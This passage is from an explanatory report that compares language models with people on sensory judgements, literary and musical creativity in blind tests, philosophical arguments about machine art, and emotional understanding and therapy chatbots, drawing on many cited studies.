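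Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful. The sighted participants' estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a second sighted group, and the blind participants' estimates correlated with that group's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the difference within each pair, GPT-4's estimates correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23), though 30 pairs are too few to make much of that contrast. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Sighted people justify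 their answers that way, and GPT-4 was trained on text they wrote.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of models' and people's judgements across the senses. GPT models were given pairs of stimuli in written form, such as two colour codes or the names of two instruments. After seeing three real human ratings, the models estimated how similar people would find each pair. The best correlations with people's average judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin.

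The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human raters agreed with each other at only 0.46. The figure for loudness may be less impressive, because the stimuli were tones labelled in decibels, and a model could do well by subtracting one number from the other. The pitch result is harder to explain by subtraction, because people hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the model's ratings also jumped at exactly twelve semitones. However, the model could have learned this from music theory books, which often mention it.

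Smell remains difficult for language models. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,010 questions about how strong and pleasant substances smell, what they smell of and how similar mixtures smell. The best model got 64.4% right.

### Where the agreement is weakest

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words. Volunteers had already rated each word on up to 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting the word is, six covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, and five covered which parts of the body they use for it. The researchers tested whether a model's ratings resembled one person's as closely as another person's did.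 The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model fell short.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and general | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Bodily action | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

All four models are now old, and GPT-4 did far better than the other three, so the study is poor evidence of a fixed limit. But the models' relative strengths are informative. They did best on how a word makes people feel, which many would have expected to be hardest, and worst on what people do with their arms and legs. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

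Matching a person's ratings as closely as another person's do is also an easier standard than it sounds. Suppose that each person's ratings combine a part that everyone shares with a private part that varies just as much. Two people's ratings will then correlate at 0.5. A model that gave only the shared part would correlate with each of them at about 0.71 (√0.5), without using any information about either person.

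A newer test complicates the good result for emotional and general scales. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that an abstract concept brings to mind. People draw on sensations, feelings and social situations to do this. The 21 models tested, taken together, differed from people by a large and consistent margin in how they did it. A model may therefore rate a word such as "justice" much as people do but produce different associations for it. This matters for replacing a novelist, whose work requires producing associations.

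### Training on images and sound

If the trouble is a lack of sensory data, training on images should help. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini, both trained partly on images, improved most over the text-only models on the scales most closely connected with sight. But GPT-4 differs from the text-only GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues saw no special improvement in GPT-4's colour judgements. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o, trained on text, images and sound, still rated words as evoking hearing, touch and internal sensations more strongly than people did.

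A model can process images without seeing them as people do. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) found that when models that process both images and text judged which pictures were alike in a given respect, their answers often differed from people's. A system trained specifically on human judgements did better. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Text-only models matched human comparisons 57% to 69% of the time, and models that also handle other media did so 52% to 57% of the time, possibly because comparisons across media are harder.

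*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) is more directly about taste. Models predicted people's overall preferences between generated images well, but they weighted particular features differently than people did and struggled to judge anatomy, style and aesthetics separately, which people find easy. Such a model can pick the picture people prefer from an ordinary set, but it could fail on an unusual picture, where the features it relies on no longer correlate with the ones people care about.

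### Mary and the colour red

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson based an argument on an imagined case. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato and what they then say. One day she leaves the room and sees something red.

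1. Before her release, Mary knew all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns something new, namely what seeing red is like.
3. So there are facts about seeing red that are not physical facts.

Daniel Dennett rejected the second premise. He thought people underestimate what knowing *everything* would involve. He argued that if someone tried to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana as her first colored object, she would notice at once, because she would already know exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her.

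David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, but does not learn a fact. Other philosophers reply that she learns an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* might be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens did. Jackson later gave up the argument's conclusion.

Under the first premise, Mary knows everything about how people respond to red, so nothing in the argument suggests that she would be bad at predicting which red dress will attract attention. In 1982 Jackson held that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If that were true, they could not have helped anybody write a symphony, and a machine would be no less capable without them. Most philosophers find this view hard to accept, because it also implies that what red is like plays no part in causing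 Mary to say "so that's what it's like".

Lewis and Nemirow's reply is more of a problem for a machine artist. They say Mary lacks the ability to imagine red, which a painter uses constantly. Mary could in principle calculate what a painter imagines, because Jackson gave her every fact. A language model has only the facts that people have recorded, so it might have no substitute for that ability.

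### Knowing what red does to people

Ordinary people, too, can know how people respond to red without knowing what red is like. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people born with the condition connect colours with emotions in much the same way as everyone else, whether they see the colour or only its name. They see some colours and have emotions, so their situation is very different from Mary's.

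People who have been blind since early life are a closer case. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people do too, but less strongly. Secondhand knowledge gave them the direction of the effect but not its full strength. Artists often need to know the strength as well, since a composer must decide whether to delay a resolution and for how long.

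Blind and sighted people may also reach similar answers in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants compared colour words. Brain activity reflected the similarity of the colours in the visual cortex of sighted participants and in language-related areas of blind participants.

### What a composer, a novelist or a counsellor needs

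The best argument that knowing how listeners respond is enough extends Newton's point that listeners respond to the sound and not to the performer's state of mind. A system that could accurately predict how listeners would respond to any piece could search for the piece with the best predicted response, and so match or beat any composer at moving an audience. Experiencing music would add nothing, because it could only improve predictions that are already accurate.

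*AromaGen* (2026) does something similar with smells, using a language model to choose mixtures of 12 basic odours that will suggest a target smell. Over 50 targets, the researchers found no evidence that people were worse at matching the model's mixtures to their targets than at matching mixtures made by human experts. Participants could then say in their own words what was wrong, and the system adjusted the mixture. The average similarity rating rose from 4.09 to 4.65, including trials in which people asked for no change. A model that had never smelled anything therefore produced recognisable smells and used people's feedback to improve them. Suggesting a known smell is a modest aim, however, and the researchers do not claim that people would mistake the results for the real thing.

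The best argument that experience is necessary is an objection to the word "whatsoever". Records of people's responses cover only works that already exist, so they can't include responses to a new one. A composer can play an unfamiliar chord and notice how it makes her feel, but a system without feelings has to extrapolate from other chords. The blind participants' mistakes show how this can fail. They reasoned well about appearance when it followed from something else they knew, but unreliably when it didn't, as with the colour of a polar bear. If the effect of a new chord is more like the polar bear's colour, the system can't work it out by reasoning from earlier music.

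For a composer, the second case is weaker than it appears, because developers can play a new piece to a thousand listeners and train the system on what they say. The listeners' responses replace the composer's own, but collecting them is slower and more expensive. This works for a song and less well for a novel, where the writer makes thousands of small choices that nobody could test on readers one at a time. A novelist without feelings would therefore need a more accurate model of the audience than a songwriter would.

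Personal experience can mislead a counsellor, even though it seems most valuable when one cannot test a sentence on a thousand other people before saying it to a client. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had come through a hardship such as bullying or unemployment judged someone failing to cope with the same hardship more harshly than other people did. A counsellor who has lost a parent knows what one such loss was like, but the client's may be quite different. To choose what to say, the counsellor needs to know how this client will take it. If the client wants to be with someone who has also grieved, accurate prediction cannot provide that.

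### Predicting groups and predicting one person

Language models predict people's average reactions fairly well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the outcomes of 70 survey experiments with American participants. Its forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though it tended to overestimate their size. Averages are more useful to someone writing for a mass market than to someone writing for a few thousand devoted readers or talking to one person.

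*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared answers from 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities with those of four models asked to answer as members of these groups. The models misportrayed the groups, as one would expect if they had learned about them largely from outsiders. They also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members.

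Predicting each person's most likely response can flatten the differences within a group. Suppose that 60% of a group would like a novel's ending and 40% would hate it. With no other information, the best guess about any one member is that she would like it. A model that always makes this guess will be right 60% of the time, but everyone in its simulated group will like the ending, so the author will not learn that some readers would hate it. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability would restore the 60/40 split, but it would not show which readers would hate the ending, and guesses about individuals would then be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

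More information about each person helps with both problems. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then predicted how each person would answer a long social survey. People do not answer such surveys identically twice, so the researchers compared the model's accuracy with how consistently each person repeated their own answers two weeks later. The model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, compared with about 71% when it had only demographic details. A counsellor hears roughly as much from a client in the first few sessions as the model got from each interview. But survey answers are much easier to predict than how a widow will take a remark about her husband. If the model's training text contained nothing like her grief, it may have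 little to go on beyond what she has told it.

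## Creative work compared with human work

People usually compare machine-made stories and songs with human ones in blind tests, where the judges do not know whether a person or a machine made each work. Researchers and critics apply four quite different standards, and the verdict in late 2026 depends on which standard is used.

| Standard | What it takes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | People can't tell the machine's work from a person's | Reached for short passages of prose, poems, songs and short classical pieces |
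| Being preferred | People choose the machine's work without knowing what made it | Reached for short passages of prose and for poems, with some evidence for songs |
| Matching the best living artists | Expert judges rate its whole, original works as highly as those of leading artists | No good evidence in any form |
| Starting a new style | Other artists take up a way of working that the machine originated | No clear case |

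An artist can start a new style that most people dislike, so success by one standard does not guarantee success by another.

### Passing as human

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program could not write music like Chopin's or Bach's unless it had lived in the world and felt things. He called the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce such pieces "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit", as he recalls in *Sounds Like Bach*.

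Two years after the book appeared, the composer David Cope began writing a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. It cuts a set of pieces by one composer into fragments and reassembles the fragments into a new piece. To keep the result coherent, each voice has to flow much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to appear in roughly the same place in the new piece as it did in the old one. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which both the shapes and the picture have to match.

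In 1995 Hofstadter found a mazurka that EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, and played it on his piano. He knew all 50 or 60 of Chopin's own mazurkas well, as he explains in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, and had expected to see through any imitation. He noticed a few small glitches, but the piece struck him as new, nostalgic and expressive.

Hofstadter then tested his lecture audiences. When he played them short two-voice pieces by Bach and by EMI, about two thirds usually picked out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and theory staff thought EMI's was the real Chopin. Cope gave his own audiences a similar test. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2003), most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly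 better. Hutson also played some of the pieces to Peter Child, a composer at MIT. Child found one EMI piece dull and repetitive but still guessed that a person had written it, partly because a change of metre and tempo seemed human.

These tests were informal, and Cope and Hofstadter chose which pieces people heard. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Hofstadter's view in 1979. He considered three explanations, all of which depressed him: Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. But the feeling in EMI's mazurka may have come from Chopin, since the program built the piece from patterns in his music. If so, a program without emotions can assemble a moving piece, though someone with emotions may still have to supply the material. The same may be true of language models.

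Readers do even worse with poems. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read describes a 2024 experiment in which Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to tell whole poems by famous poets from AI imitations. The readers were right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

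How well people can tell AI songs from human ones depends on how the songs are paired. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) played listeners one human song and one AI song and asked which was which. Listeners did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but they did better when the two songs were similar. A large difference in genre, such as between a ballad and a dance track, probably hides subtler clues, such as an artificial-sounding voice.

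How human AI music sounds also depends on the generator. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who knew nothing about the composer rated 76 AI songs, in genres from swing and soul to dubstep, on how human they sounded. Half the songs came from Suno and half from Stable Audio, and Suno's scored 1.39 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Suno song would outscore a randomly chosen Stable Audio song about 84% of the time.

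### Being preferred

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a blind comparison of literary prose by humans and AI. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts. For each piece, the writers imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. They received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. They earned $75 per piece and had no time limit. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of passages, each with one by a human and one by a model.

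The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left out the passages that the writers had to recreate. Each copy then wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, giving another 90 pairs.

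The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it in style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage.

| Judges and question | Models given instructions only | GPT-4o trained on the author's books |
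|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If the machine wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))². For experts judging the trained copies on style, the ratio is 8.16, but this means the machine won 74% of the time, or slightly less than three to one. (The published shares for the trained copies fit this formula, and the first column of percentages follows from it.)

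The narrowest margin is the experts' 58% for quality, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger margins from the same project. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before the extra training and the machine's in 62% after it. Since 82.7% is 124 of 150 pairs, these figures probably count each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges.

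The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 on the first set of pairs, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their average preference therefore combines very different tastes.

The extra training seems to have worked partly by removing the usual signs of machine prose, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from the trained copies. Training a model and generating enough raw text to fill a novel cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not cover the considerable work of turning raw text into a coherent book.

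These results show that a machine can write short literary imitations that experts like slightly better than those of talented young writers, but not that it can write good fiction unaided. The writers and the machines all worked from summaries of what happened in the passage, so none of them had to invent a plot or a character, and the human writers were not using their own voices. The trained copies had also learned from every book by the author, while the writers' instructions included only 20 excerpts. The judges never compared the machine's passage with the celebrated author's for quality.

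The most popular test since then has been a New York Times quiz in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54% preferred the AI text. Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* lists the quiz's five pairs of passages as literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. One of the human passages came from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, but the 54% is an average over all five pairs, so it doesn't show that readers preferred the AI text to McCarthy's. FlowingData (2026) points out that such short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence.

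Read doubts that these quizzes measure preference. He thinks readers may guess which text a person wrote, often wrongly, and then choose it because they want to prefer human writing. The evidence on authorship labels is mixed. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found a bias towards writing that people believe to be human, while *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect in short fiction. Researchers could test Read's suggestion by asking each reader for both a guess and a preference, then checking whether those who correctly identify the machine's passage still prefer it. Read also notes that such a quiz closely resembles the ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

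People seem to have an advantage over AI in longer texts, though the best evidence comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of excerpts of about 8,000 words from French, Polish and Japanese novels. After reading straight through, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the human version about one time in ten. When they compared the texts closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements, a reliable difference. Original fiction of the same length would probably be harder for a machine, because a translator doesn't have to invent the plot or characters.

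There is less evidence about preferences in music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which listeners who were not told where the songs came from preferred the AI songs 66.7% of the time. Both the generators and the songs people compare them with have changed since then.

Some people also choose fiction that they know AI wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small group of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some of them repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. These readers can get exactly the story they want within seconds, which no novelist offers, so their choice of AI fiction does not show that they think it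 is better written.

### How similar work can win single comparisons

AI-generated stories resemble one another more than human stories do. For a 2025 study, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories of about 1,500 words, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The local details varied, but in most of the stories, someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. *Echoes in AI* found that when GPT-4 and Llama 3 continued the same opening many times, they reused plot elements but rarely reproduced those in the human author's version.

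People who use AI for ideas can also produce work that is more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with suggestions from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

A judge who sees one machine story and one human story cannot notice whether the machine's plots are repetitive. Suppose a reader gives an average human story 6 out of 10 and the first machine story 7, but rates each later machine story half a point lower because its plot is familiar. The machine wins every comparison between first stories. But its fourth story scores only 5.5, and a reader choosing a whole shelf of books would do better with the human authors.

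Uniform quality has a similar effect. As an invented example, suppose machine stories average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, and human stories average 55 with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a normal distribution, the machine story wins about two thirds of random comparisons. But the best of a thousand human stories will typically score about 87, and the best of a thousand machine stories only about 76. A machine that wins most random comparisons may therefore still fall short of the best living writers, though nobody has established how much the quality of machine fiction varies.

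Developers can make the output more varied by raising the temperature, or by training a separate copy of the model on each of several authors, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with 30. Those copies presumably wrote less like one another than repeated runs of a single model would, but the variety came from the human authors.

### Matching the best living artists

Literary prizes come closer to this standard than quizzes do, because judges read whole, original stories and compare them with thousands of others. In 2026, critics alleged that AI had written the winners of two such prizes.

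The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words, received 7,806 entries, according to Deccan Herald's *AI writing debate*. In May, soon after Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago won the Caribbean regional prize for "The Serpent in the Grove", the AI detector Pangram classified the story as entirely AI-written. A judge had called its language "sublime". For an article in The Atlantic, a Pangram researcher also checked 75 regional winners going back to 2012. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the detector flagged three of the five from 2026 and none from before 2025. Nazir denied using AI. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that he had not, and that he won the overall prize in June.

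In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had also flagged "The Blue Fighter", the story for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza said he had based the story on his family's experiences (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). Other people asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. The prize's trustees had an independent investigator examine the files. On 11 November, they announced on the Caine Prize's *Press* page that four drafts recorded up to 27 hours of work, that they had found no evidence of generative AI, and that the award stood.

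Neither case is good evidence that a machine can win a major prize, since both organisations concluded that a person wrote the story. A detector's result isn't enough on its own to settle such disputes. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 150 human passages in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. A 2% rate would mean roughly 150 false accusations among 7,806 honest entries.

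Other prizes have gone to writers who disclosed using AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that three of the four general winners of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award in 2026 had used AI, though one apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. In 2021 a collection of AI poems won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry. Two people had trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. The Slovak case is the strongest on Yu's list, but people did a large part of a poet's work by recognising which poems were worth keeping.

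Several writers argued in 2026 that model prose is competent but lifeless. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, distinguishes problems with checkable answers from vague ones, such as how to live a good life. He thinks models are excellent at the first kind, but that getting better at it doesn't make them better at the second. Good prose needs both abilities, and everything the models write bores him, even when he asks the leading ones to imitate his own essays. He adds that the journalist Jasmine Sun, the novelist and neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the essayist Sam Kriss, who have little else in common, reached the same conclusion. He thinks developers can't reduce this fault because they can't measure it.

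These writers knew they were reading a machine's work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers after telling them that they had preferred some AI passages, and many said they no longer trusted their own judgement. The study also counts against Mastroianni's explanation, because extra training on good books improved the prose without anyone measuring what was wrong with it. But Mastroianni is describing whole essays and their ideas, which a 450-word passage with its content supplied does not test. He says he would give in if a model wrote posts that sounded like him but were better. A fair test would be to mix such posts into his newsletter for several months and see whether subscribers who had agreed to the experiment liked them as much as his own.

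The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues more generally, in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, that art results from a great many choices. A 10,000-word story requires about 10,000 of them, but someone who types a 100-word prompt makes only about 100. The model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang adds that small choices matter as much as large ones. Even a thriller would probably be much less gripping if someone replaced each sentence with another that meant the same.

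Chiang's description fits the two conditions in the fiction study fairly well. Experts mostly disliked what the models wrote from instructions alone, and they liked the output of the trained copies, which were designed to imitate. But besides averaging and imitation, a model can also be trained to choose words for their effect on readers, using learned scores for taste, although such scores have serious faults. The argument about choices would fail if expert judges, reading blind, regularly ranked a model's whole stories as highly as those of leading writers, when the model had worked from short prompts with no author to imitate.

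Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate, which he thinks a model lacks. An apology, for example, matters because somebody means it, even if the words are ordinary. Like Searle's objection, this argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so no blind comparison could count against it. It may still be a reason to prefer human novels. Chiang accepts that programs might one day do anything a person can, though he did not expect it within a few years.

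### Starting a new style

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that machines cannot achieve the highest kind of creativity. He uses the example of Arnold Schoenberg, who conducted a concert in Vienna in March 1913 at which the audience rioted during a song by his pupil Alban Berg. Both composers would have done badly in a preference test that evening, but Schoenberg's methods later reached film scores and jazz.

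1. The most creative artists change the standards by which people judge art.
2. Such a change counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good, because people see in it a vision of how the world should be.
3. People who know that a work came from an algorithm cannot properly see it that way.
4. So a machine cannot be creative in this sense.

Kelly concedes that engineers could easily build a machine whose music differed from accepted music as much as Schoenberg's did, and that a machine might write pieces in Bach's style that some experts thought better than Bach's own. But he denies that anyone could rightly treat the machine's new music the way Schoenberg's audience eventually treated his.

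Kelly's argument depends mostly on its third premise. People often find a vision of life in works whose makers they know nothing about, such as folk songs and cave paintings. Kelly would answer that they assume a human maker. He admits that a culture might come to credit machines with creativity, but says this would happen because people had "denigrated" themselves. With that qualification, acceptance by a community no longer settles whether machines are creative, and it becomes difficult to say what evidence could prove him wrong. The claim is easier to test without the qualification, because it would be false if musicians adopted a way of composing that they knew a machine had originated, and kept using it because it expressed something they cared about.

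Go players already study and copy moves that AlphaGo and its successors introduced. Kelly discounts this example because Go has an objective measure of success and music does not. The distinction is fair, and it means that people would have to come to accept a machine-made style gradually, as they did Schoenberg's.

He has another argument against machines vastly surpassing people, which he applies to mathematics. If experts can understand a machine's proof, the machine has not vastly surpassed them, and if they can't, it has not proved anything to them. But understanding an achievement is much easier than producing it. Almost none of the millions of people who can follow Beethoven's Fifth Symphony could have written it.

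As of 2026, AI has not created a style of its own, but this is weak evidence about the future, because language models and song generators have been widely available for only a few years and new styles can take decades to win acceptance. The use of ratings in training is a better reason to doubt that AI will create one, since listeners may rate unfamiliar work poorly, and the Viennese audience of 1913 would have given Berg's song a very low score.

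## Emotional understanding, comfort and persuasion

Empathy covers several separate abilities. If a man writes to a friend that he has just cleared out his late mother's flat, the friend might recognise that he feels guilty as well as sad, write a fitting reply, help him feel better over the following months, and feel some of his sadness herself. A con artist can recognise what people feel without caring about them, and a devoted brother can share someone's grief and still say the wrong thing. Claims that AI is more empathetic than people mostly rest on tests of recognising emotions and writing a fitting reply.

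### Recognising emotions

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average. People in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about what to do, for example when a colleague tells you he has lost his job and starts crying, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. On one of the tests of how to manage difficult emotions, the models scored 78% and people scored 52%.

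Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, that is better than about 84% of people. The comparison groups were mostly students, along with some university staff and online workers, so the results don't show how the models compare with people who are unusually good at this, such as experienced therapists.

The models may have been trained on some of the questions, since all the questions for three of the five tests are online. But GPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. People found them about as hard as the originals, and raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close copies of any old one. A system that had only memorised answers could not have done this, though writing good questions is a different skill from answering unfamiliar ones.

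The answer keys are another weakness. For some tests, psychologists derived the correct answers from theories of emotion or conflict management, so an ordinary person who disagrees with the theory loses marks. A model could have learned those theories from textbooks.

A multiple-choice test also supplies much of what a person would otherwise have to work out. The test-taker reads that the colleague is "very sad and desperate", whereas in an office somebody would have to notice that he had gone quiet. The test-taker then chooses from a list of responses, without having to ask him anything. The researchers left out one test's section on reading nonverbal cues. They cite work claiming that software now recognises emotions from video, audio and text as accurately as people do, so machines may have this ability even though the study did not test it.

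### Choosing what to say

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies by GPT-4 and by people to ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, which the researchers had written. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account. Ten online workers also wrote replies, and the researchers kept those by the five whom a panel had ranked as most compassionate. In later experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers trained to answer calls to a Toronto crisis line. Altogether, 556 judges read the replies in pairs, rated how compassionate each was from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

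In the first experiment, where the judges did not know who had written what, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the selected online workers averaged 3.50. The effect size was 0.73, meaning the average gap was 0.73 times the standard deviation of the gap across judges. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about three in four judges gave GPT-4 the higher average. Its lead over the crisis responders was slightly larger, at 0.83 points. Judges chose GPT-4's reply 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written each reply, and 62% of the time when they did. GPT-4's advantage was bigger when the story was sad.

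The crisis responders did no better than the selected online workers, which suggests the test may not measure what crisis responders are good at. They are trained for telephone calls, in which they have to listen, judge whether the caller is in danger and keep a conversation going. Writing a single paragraph requires little of that. There were also only five experts, so the result depends heavily on how well those five happened to write.

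Length may explain part of AI's advantage in some of these comparisons. Quartz (2026) discusses a well-known study in which a chatbot's answers to medical questions on Reddit seemed more empathetic than doctors' answers. The doctors' median answer was 52 words long, compared with 211 for the chatbot, and the doctors were answering strangers online between patients. Time pressure matters less in another study Quartz describes, in which 13 licensed therapists and GPT-4 responded to written scenarios about couples. The 830 participants could not reliably tell the answers apart, and they scored GPT-4 higher on warmth and connection.

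In most of these studies, bystanders rated how a reply to someone else's trouble sounded, and a person can learn to sound compassionate in writing without helping anyone much. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) also points out that claims of superior AI empathy come from experiments in which models replied to short emotional passages. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite one experiment in which the recipients themselves gave the ratings. The recipients also felt more heard by AI replies, but the advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written them.

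### Helping someone over weeks and months

To find out whether a chatbot makes people better off, researchers randomly assign some people to use it and later compare them with people who did not. The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, describes a trial with 210 participants and a month of treatment. *The big issue*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, reports that symptoms fell by 51% over eight weeks among users with depression, and that many users said they felt the chatbot cared about them.

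The comparison group in that trial was on a waiting list and improved a little over half as much, partly because people tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad. So the 51% is not the effect of Therabot alone. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk, so the trial did not test a machine working without human help.

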